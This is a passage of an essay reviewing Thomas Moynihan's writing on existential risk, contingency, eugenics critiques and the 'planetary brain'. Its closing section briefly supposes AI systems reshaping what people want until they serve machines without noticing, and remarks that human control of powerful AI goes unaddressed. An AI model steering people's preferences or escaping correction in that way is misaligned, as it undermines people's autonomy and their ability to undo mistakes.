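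Maheshwari (2023), who reviewed *X-Risk* for the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, thinks the Kantian approach is original and valuable in a field where most philosophers argue from consequences. But she separates explaining why people care about extinction from justifying what they might do to prevent it. If only rational nature has absolute value, ending all non-rational life on Earth may be acceptable when humanity could not survive otherwise, but many people would find that abhorrent. Kant also believed in duties to oneself, and it is unclear how those would apply if some people had to sacrifice themselves for humanity to survive.

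Maheshwari also sees a difficulty in combining Kant with the more familiar case for preventing extinction. Moynihan writes that "to give up the fight to maximise value" is to submit immorally to extinction. Kant asks people to respect persons, which doesn't obviously cover people who may never exist. Maheshwari leaves these questions open, along with how much any individual must do about existential risk. She judges the book favourably.

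### Whether people make value or find it

About six months after *X-Risk* came out, Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that he had "imbued too much unique significance on humanity". Wiblin had noticed that the book sometimes treats value as a fact that would hold without anybody to recognise it, and sometimes as something humans bestow on the world. Moynihan admitted the tension and traced it to the German Enlightenment. He said that people who throw off tradition can seem to be inventing values when they are really discovering them. Kant had argued that harming animals is wrong only because it might degrade humans, which Moynihan now thought was "kind of a ridiculous view".

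He had since read more of Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, and had come to think that people discover value rather than create it. Ord had also impressed on him the difference between moral agents, who can act on reasons, and moral patients, whose welfare matters whether or not they can act on reasons. On his revised view, a world of animals without people would still contain value, but the amount would rise and fall without anyone directing it. Humans are important, in his view, because they can work out what is good and deliberately produce more of it.

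The revision solves a problem that Moynihan called Epicurean. If humans are the source of all value, it is hard to say why their extinction would be bad, since nobody would be left for whom it was a loss. Under the revision, value doesn't depend on humans, so their extinction is a loss even if nobody is left to regret it. But protecting moral agents then becomes one goal among others, and its importance depends on whether they do more good than harm, which is hard to judge if farm animals count as moral patients.

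On the revised view, humanity should also do more than survive. Moynihan told FUTURES Podcast that humanity has something like an obligation to "fix the cosmos" by spreading life through it, and compared the energy that stars pour into empty space to an art gallery on fire. He denied that this was human-centred, saying that other species have intrinsic value too and that humans are merely "the only evaluators that we currently know of". Like Buffon, he thinks an empty universe is a waste. Buffon concluded from this that the universe must be full, whereas Moynihan concludes that somebody should fill it, a judgement he still has to defend.

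### Values nobody has discovered yet

Moynihan's second argument depends much less on Kant. People correct their mistakes and pass the corrections on, so later generations know things that earlier ones could not have guessed, including things about morality. His main example is extinction itself, which for most of history nobody knew they had to prevent. That is unlikely to be the last discovery of its kind. There are probably good things that nobody has thought of yet, and people can find them only if history continues. He credits Bostrom with the underlying idea of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open.

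This is the better argument, because it works whether people create value or discover it. It can also be used to answer the pessimists. If humanity survives and later learns that it should not have, it can still choose to end, but nobody can reverse extinction if humanity should have survived.

But waiting harms those who suffer in the meantime, and the future may bring new ways of doing harm as well as new moral knowledge. An open choice is worth most to people who will choose well, so the argument favours protecting humanity's ability to notice its errors, rather than survival by any means. A permanent tyranny could keep the species alive while destroying that ability. Moynihan would probably agree, since he told FUTURES Podcast that "value is just the ability to correct ourselves". The remark makes clear that he most wants to save this ability, though it is odd as a definition, because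 nobody can correct an error without some standard of what is right.

### What the history can justify

In 2020 Moynihan said that the history itself also offers a "novel argument" for working on existential risk, because the concern grew out of centuries of inquiry and is not a passing fad. He said that people were "historically bound" to discover it, which is hard to reconcile with his insistence that nothing guarantees progress.

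The history gives some support to the factual premises. If scientists kept finding, as they gave up flattering assumptions, that intelligent life is less secure than they had thought, that is evidence about the world. The history gives much less support to the moral conclusion. A long history shows that a belief isn't a fad, but the belief in plenitude, since abandoned, had a longer one. Moynihan himself rejects the kind of history, associated with Nietzsche, Marx and Freud, that discredits beliefs by exposing their irrational origins, and by the same reasoning respectable origins don't prove a belief.

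In his 2021 review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Harper disputes how respectable the origins were. His main charge is against Moynihan. The word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*, an omission Harper calls "obviously intentional". He says that Moynihan glosses over the eugenicists' preoccupation with extinction and describes their plans in euphemisms. He also says that Moynihan wants to rehabilitate their ideas, and as evidence he quotes Moynihan's statement that the way to the future "is the path of bioenhancement".

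Harper's best example is Haldane, whose programme Moynihan describes as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Moynihan also says that Haldane's idea of growing embryos outside the womb anticipated Shulamith Firestone's radical feminism. But in *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined that the technique had saved civilisation from the "greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population".

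Harper also criticizes existential risk research as a field. He thinks its researchers share a belief that took shape among British eugenicists after the First World War, that humans alone have a moral duty to survive, "whatever the cost". He is also uneasy that billionaires pay for so much of the research. But he does not accuse the researchers of malice. He found Moynihan "thoughtful, modest" when they once sat on a panel together, and he thought it a stretch for Torres to write that Bostrom's philosophy had all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe.

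Harper is right that Moynihan leaves out eugenics, a serious gap in a history of how people came to fear for the species. But he does not prove that the omission was deliberate or that Moynihan wants to revive eugenics. "Bioenhancement" can mean changes that people choose for themselves, which is very different from deciding who may have children. In *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, an EA Forum post, one defender of longtermism calls the claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics "farcical", but accepts that some proposals for making the world safer could worsen inequality.

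The eugenicists are also a problem for Moynihan's moral argument. In 1934 the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that "man can become the conscious trustee of Evolution", which is very close to Moynihan's picture of a species growing up by taking charge of its fate. Two years later Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it widely adopted eugenics. If all other duties rest on the duty to survive, it is hard to see why that duty should not override the rights of the people it is meant to protect. Kant's answer is that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, but Moynihan would have to rank that rule above the duty to survive.

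Moynihan had already granted in 2020 that Enlightenment thinkers often extended their universalism only to some people, with "tragic and criminal consequences", but he argued that their failure to live up to their ideals is no case against the ideals. On FUTURES Podcast, he also criticised the population-control writers of the 1950s and 1960s because some of them had recommended sterilisation programmes for the developing world. His 2020 argument is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but a weaker answer to Harper, because Haldane and Huxley believed that eugenics served their ideals. Moynihan does not seem to have replied to the review in print.

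## Work since X-Risk on contingency and machine intelligence

After *X-Risk*, Moynihan moved from asking whether humanity can end to asking how differently the whole future can go. He wanted to know how people came to believe that a single event, such as extinction, could have permanent consequences. In 2021 he was planning a book provisionally titled *The Genesis of the High-Stakes Worldview*. In 2023 the author's note to his *Predicting the Future of Mind* described a book in progress about how people discovered that present actions can scar the entire future of life on Earth. That sounds much like the book he published in 2026, but the note gives no title, and it isn't certain that either plan became that book.

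Moynihan's *Making history cosmic, making cosmic history* (2022), a chapter in Charles Cockell's collection *The Institutions of Extraterrestrial Liberty*, traces the suggestion that spreading life beyond Earth might be good for the universe as well as for humanity. The suggestion has little force in an eternal universe, where life has already had unlimited chances to spread and will have unlimited more. If the chances are finite, life could change the universe permanently or miss its opportunity to do so.

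### The missed bus and the non-ergodic universe

*The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought* is 74 pages long and runs from the Stone Age to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Something is contingent if it could have gone otherwise, through chance or choice. Moynihan's example is missing a bus he would have caught if he hadn't stopped to buy a coffee. People reason this way about their own lives all the time, and could hardly praise or blame anybody if they didn't. The book is about how far beyond a single life people have thought this reasoning applies. Moynihan calls the limit the Horizon of Contingency. Past it, people fall back on the principle of plenitude, so nothing anyone does seems to make a permanent difference.

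He borrows a distinction from physics to make this more exact. An ergodic system, in his definition, keeps returning to every state it can be in. A non-ergodic system never reaches all its possible states, because some events permanently rule out others. Suppose that a living species has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in each age, and that a vanished one has a 10 per cent chance of coming back. In the long run it will exist about half the time, whether or not it exists today. If the chance of coming back is zero, its first extinction is permanent. Mathematicians call a state with no way out an absorbing state, and extinction is Moynihan's main example.

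He also mistakenly describes ergodic systems as "memoryless". In probability theory, a process is memoryless if its next step depends only on its present state, which is true of both the species that can return and the one that can't. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, which needs only the absorbing state. An earlier entry on Edge, a website where scientists write for the public, had already applied the idea to biology, calling the evolution of life "profoundly" non-ergodic.

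Moynihan thinks that in antiquity the Horizon of Contingency stopped at a person's own lifetime or, at most, their city or nation. He limits his history to the tradition that led to Western science, but he mentions the Kulin of south-eastern Australia, who believed that their universe would end if they stopped exchanging axes. This case is more awkward for him than he allows, because the Kulin apparently concluded without telescopes or fossils that the fate of everything depended on their actions. Moynihan could reply that they had no evidence for this, and his book is at its best as a history of the evidence.

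### From al-Ghazālī to Stephen Jay Gould

Moynihan's work since *X-Risk* explains more of the logic behind the medieval part of the story. In 1095 al-Ghazālī described events that would break the usual pattern of cause and effect without contradiction, and argued that nobody can prove by logic that a cause must have its effect. Around 1300 John Duns Scotus turned this way of thinking into a definition, writing that an event is contingent if "the opposite of it could be actual at the very moment it occurs". The alternative need never happen at any other time. Moynihan calls this synchronic possibility, because the alternatives are simultaneous.

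Moynihan connects Scotus's definition to two surprising later developments, probability theory and utilitarianism. Around 1550 Gerolamo Cardano, a polymath who often gambled for a living, treated each throw of a die as one result from a fixed set, which let him count chances. People had gambled since ancient times without arriving at a theory of probability, and Moynihan suggests that they lacked the idea of simultaneous alternatives. That may be part of the explanation, but Cardano wrote some 250 years after Scotus, and Moynihan doesn't show that Cardano drew on him. Moynihan also suggests that Scotus's logic paved the way for utilitarianism, since there is little point in choosing the action with the best results if every outcome comes about sooner or later. The connection he offers is logical rather than historical, and he says only that Scotus's logic "may" have had this effect.

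For a long time, people who accepted contingency in politics did not apply it elsewhere. Pascal wrote that if Cleopatra's nose had been different, the whole face of the earth would have changed, but he also thought that inventions and human goodness merely come and go from age to age.

Physicists later changed how much future people thought there was to lose. In 1854 William Thomson calculated that the Sun could not keep shining as it does now for another 300,000 years, and by the end of the century most estimates were around ten million years. Unlike Torres, Moynihan thinks the prediction of a dying Sun made people care less about the long run, because so little of it seemed to be left. After Marie Curie's work on radium, physicists guessed that atomic energy powered the stars, and by 1920 Arthur Eddington thought the Sun could last another 15 billion years. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin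 concluded that people with ages ahead of them should think about the remote effects of their actions.

People could still look beyond the Solar System for reassurance. The French socialist Louis-Auguste Blanqui had written in 1872 that everybody has exact doubles on other worlds, and that there is therefore no progress. His argument relied on an endless past, which the Big Bang theory contradicted. Biologists were slower to give up the belief that evolution would eventually produce something like a human being. Darwin had written in 1860 that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died, the reptiles would in time develop as highly as mammals. In the 1980s, evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs suggested that successful animals could die out through bad luck, and that without the asteroid, humans might never have existed.

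Stephen Jay Gould thought in 1989 that if the tape of life were replayed from the beginning, the result would be very different. He found this exhilarating, and a source of freedom and moral responsibility, and Moynihan agrees. But the asteroid is an odd foundation for responsibility, because nobody chose it. Moynihan told RNZ in 2025 that the smallest disturbance can change the whole future, and he hoped that knowing this would encourage collective responsibility. It could just as easily discourage it, because if catching a bus alters the far future in ways nobody can foresee, the passenger has no reason to expect the change to be for the better. The main consequence of extinction, however, is easy to foresee, so the contingency of everything else adds less to the case for preventing it than Moynihan suggests.

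The book is careless with some dates. It puts the centenary of *On the Origin of Species* in 1969 rather than 1959, and has Ibn Rushd, who was born in 1126, commenting on Aristotle around 1100. A more interesting problem is that Moynihan's method makes a history of contingency read as if inquiry had followed a single path to the present. He calls the method "recollective reconstruction", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Brandom, and means by it that he gives past inquiry a continuity the inquirers could not have seen. He is honest about this, and admits that medieval theologians had no idea they were helping to found modern science. He had been more cautious in *Predicting the Future of Mind*, where he doubted that a replay of scientific inquiry would end somewhere unrecognisable but also thought that some theories may look best only because nobody has conceived of the alternatives.

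### Deep Possibility

Moynihan uses the term Deep Possibility, by analogy with deep space and deep time, for the realisation that far more is possible than will ever become actual. It reverses the principle of plenitude. A calculation Leibniz made in 1715 helps explain the difference. He supposed that a book of 100 million letters could record a year of the world's public history. Because the number of such books is finite, he concluded that history must eventually repeat itself. With a much longer book, he reached the same conclusion about private lives, and expected to live in Hanover again, writing to the same friends.

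The argument proves less than Leibniz thought. Given endless time, some year must repeat, but not every year has to. There may also be too little time to guarantee even one repeat. With an alphabet of 24 letters, the number of possible books has about 138 million digits, while the age of the universe in years has eleven. At one book a year, almost none of the possible histories could happen even once, and including every planet astronomers could ever observe would hardly change the result.

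Moynihan's best modern example comes from the biologist David Raup, who used a computer in the 1960s to study the shapes a snail's shell could have. Raup called the full range of possible shapes a morphospace, and found that real shells occupy only a small region of it. Moynihan thinks computer simulation is doing for possibility what the telescope did for space.

How irreplaceable this makes humanity depends on how exact a replacement has to be. Moynihan has good reason to say that no species from Earth will evolve again elsewhere, because each is the product of a history that will not recur. It is less clear that nothing similar will evolve. Several lineages of crustaceans have separately evolved the shape of a crab, and intelligence may evolve more than once too. That would not console someone who cares about human beings in particular. But the imperative in *X-Risk* was to preserve beings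 who can reason about right and wrong, and those could in principle arise anywhere.

In *Life as Slime* (2025), an essay for Asimov Press, Moynihan attacks the idea, which Stephen Hawking repeated on television, that the human race is "just" chemical scum. He traces such comparisons to a time when scientists thought life sprang up everywhere. In 1832 the German physician Ferdinand von Ritgen imagined the first human babies growing in giant flowers in the riverside mud. If life arises that easily, comparing it to mould makes some sense. Astronomers have since searched for life beyond Earth without finding any, so Moynihan thinks people should drop the "just". He grants that nobody knows how improbable the origin of life was, and that rarity alone doesn't make anything valuable.

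Astronomers have found no signs of intelligent life beyond Earth. In the 2026 book, he concludes from this that either life cannot spread far from where it began, perhaps because technological species don't last, or humans are the first and perhaps the only minds able to wonder why. Another possible explanation is that astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky and could easily have missed such signs.

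A larger gap is that the Big Bang implies a finite past but not a finite space. If space is infinite, and matter elsewhere is much like matter here, then everything with any chance of happening does happen somewhere, and Blanqui was right about the doubles. Moynihan concedes that people can still look for this sort of comfort in multiverses and cyclical cosmologies, which he calls exotic. But infinite space is not exotic, and many cosmologists take it seriously. He would do better to say that the doubles don't help, because nobody could ever reach them and the people who die in a catastrophe here still die.

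In *Life as Slime*, Moynihan hopes that biotechnologists will enrich the universe by creating organisms that evolution never produced. He has also written about the dangers of creating new life, in a Big Think essay on mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria. Moynihan places this worry in a centuries-old history of fears that scientists will release something they cannot control.

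### The planetary brain

Moynihan expects people to be most wrong about what is possible when they think about minds. *Predicting the Future of Mind* lists confident predictions that failed. Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody would ever know the chemical composition of the stars, but the spectroscope arrived in 1859. In 1928 the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan thought atomic energy might at most keep a few popcorn sellers in business. Moynihan infers that people will go on underestimating what is possible, and that nobody yet has any idea how many kinds of mind there could be. His list is one-sided, because scientists have also overestimated things. In *Life as Slime* he mentions that many once believed in jungles on Venus.

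Moynihan is much less sympathetic to the belief that evolution is heading towards greater minds. Big Think's *The philosophers who predicted “ultimate” forms of consciousness* is about writers who took the oyster as the humblest kind of mind and speculated about minds far above the human one. *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, Moynihan's 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, follows the same belief to its largest scale. It begins with *Brain*, a play by Lionel Britton that opened in London in April 1930, in which humanity builds an artificial brain in the Sahara. The brain grows until it does all the world's thinking, and people come to work like its neurons. Britton, a self-educated socialist with Stalinist sympathies, approved of this. At the end of the play, the brain is drifting through space towards a collision with a star and regrets that people did not combine sooner.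 Bertrand Russell admired Britton but disliked the comparison between a society and a body, and asked whether there was any reason to suppose that hair and nails like being cut.

The idea that such a brain was destined to appear came partly from the American geologist James Dwight Dana's work on crustaceans. Dana surveyed them in the Pacific on an expedition that set out in 1838, and noticed that several groups had come to look like crabs, with a large head and a tucked-in abdomen. In 1852 he named this tendency cephalization. He took it for a law that all animal evolution tended towards bigger heads and brains, and by 1864 he was announcing an "Era of Mind". Darwin called the theory "madness", but others took it up. After telegraph cables were laid under the Atlantic, the planet itself seemed to some to be growing a nervous system, and in 1877 the philosopher Ernst Kapp printed cross-sections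 of a cable and a nerve side by side. Moynihan thinks Dana was flattering himself by portraying the whole animal kingdom as striving to become human.

Dana's theory also influenced Vladimir Vernadsky, the Russian mineralogist who popularised the idea of the noosphere, a layer of thought that reorganises the planet as life had done before it. In the 1920s Vernadsky wondered whether atomic energy would lead to self-destruction. Yet in 1943, during the Second World War, he dismissed fears of extinction, arguing that the noosphere "is not a contingent phenomenon" and has very deep roots. Moynihan's book amounts to a reply to Vernadsky's assumption that anything so long in the making must be secure. If the noosphere is the product of a long series of accidents, its long history only makes it harder to replace.

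### Artificial intelligence and power

Some people who believed in planetary control had alarming plans. In 1940 the Soviet agronomist Viktor Sytin proposed using 10,000 aeroplanes to paint Greenland black, to melt the ice and give farmers more land. Moynihan sees the human capacity for this kind of stupidity as a good reason not to concentrate power. A world brain could impose its mistakes on the whole planet at once, and he thinks that "an ocean of smaller errors might be more tolerable". He doesn't entirely defend the present disorder, and mentions "planetary subsidiarity", in which each power belongs to the lowest level that can use it properly.

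This is sensible for errors that stay small, but not for extinction. If 100 independent groups each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 9.5 per cent. A single authority with the same one in 1,000 chance would be far safer, though a reckless or tyrannical one might not be. For dangers like these, the lowest workable level may be the whole planet, in which case subsidiarity leads back towards world government, a problem Moynihan leaves open.

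He also rejects the biological argument for a world brain, which appeals to the several times evolution has merged independent organisms into a larger whole. The mitochondria in human cells descend from free-living bacteria, and worker ants have lost their wings and their fertility. Moynihan doesn't want people to merge in this way, and he denies that these examples give them any reason to, because "nature cannot teach us how we ought to act". He admires the same separation of facts from values in Kant.

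At the same time, he doubts that the human individual is the final form of agency. One of his reasons is that intelligence is something a system does, whatever its material, so even a market can count as a kind of intelligence. Another is that "the human individual" is a very recent category. The second reason is weak, since universal suffrage is also recent, and that is no reason to give it up. The first leaves open whether a larger agent would feel anything. Moynihan discusses a 1912 novel by Gaston de Pawlowski in which trade and machinery gradually combine into an organism that rules the planet without being conscious. Ord had taught Moynihan to distinguish moral agents from moral patients, and Pawlowski's organism would not be a patient, because nothing could be good or bad for it.

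Moynihan was more hopeful about AI when he spoke to RNZ. He said that intelligence "has never been brain-bound", because people learn from those around them and have always changed along with their tools. If the world avoids catastrophe, he expects people to cooperate with AI systems and to want different things as a result, though he doesn't expect this process to end in a utopia. He was unsure whether a world brain is feasible, but said that individuals will necessarily suffer "something like a loss of autonomy" if global coordination keeps increasing. He declined to say how likely human extinction is.

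Neither the essay nor the interview deals with how to keep a powerful AI under human control. It is also hard to tell what Moynihan would count as a bad outcome, short of catastrophe. If machines change what people want, people may end up content with an arrangement they would once have rejected. In Pawlowski's novel, people don't notice that they have begun to serve the machines. Moynihan's best test is probably one he had already suggested on FUTURES Podcast, the ability to correct mistakes. By that standard, cooperation with AI is going well as long as people can still decide it was a mistake and do something about it.
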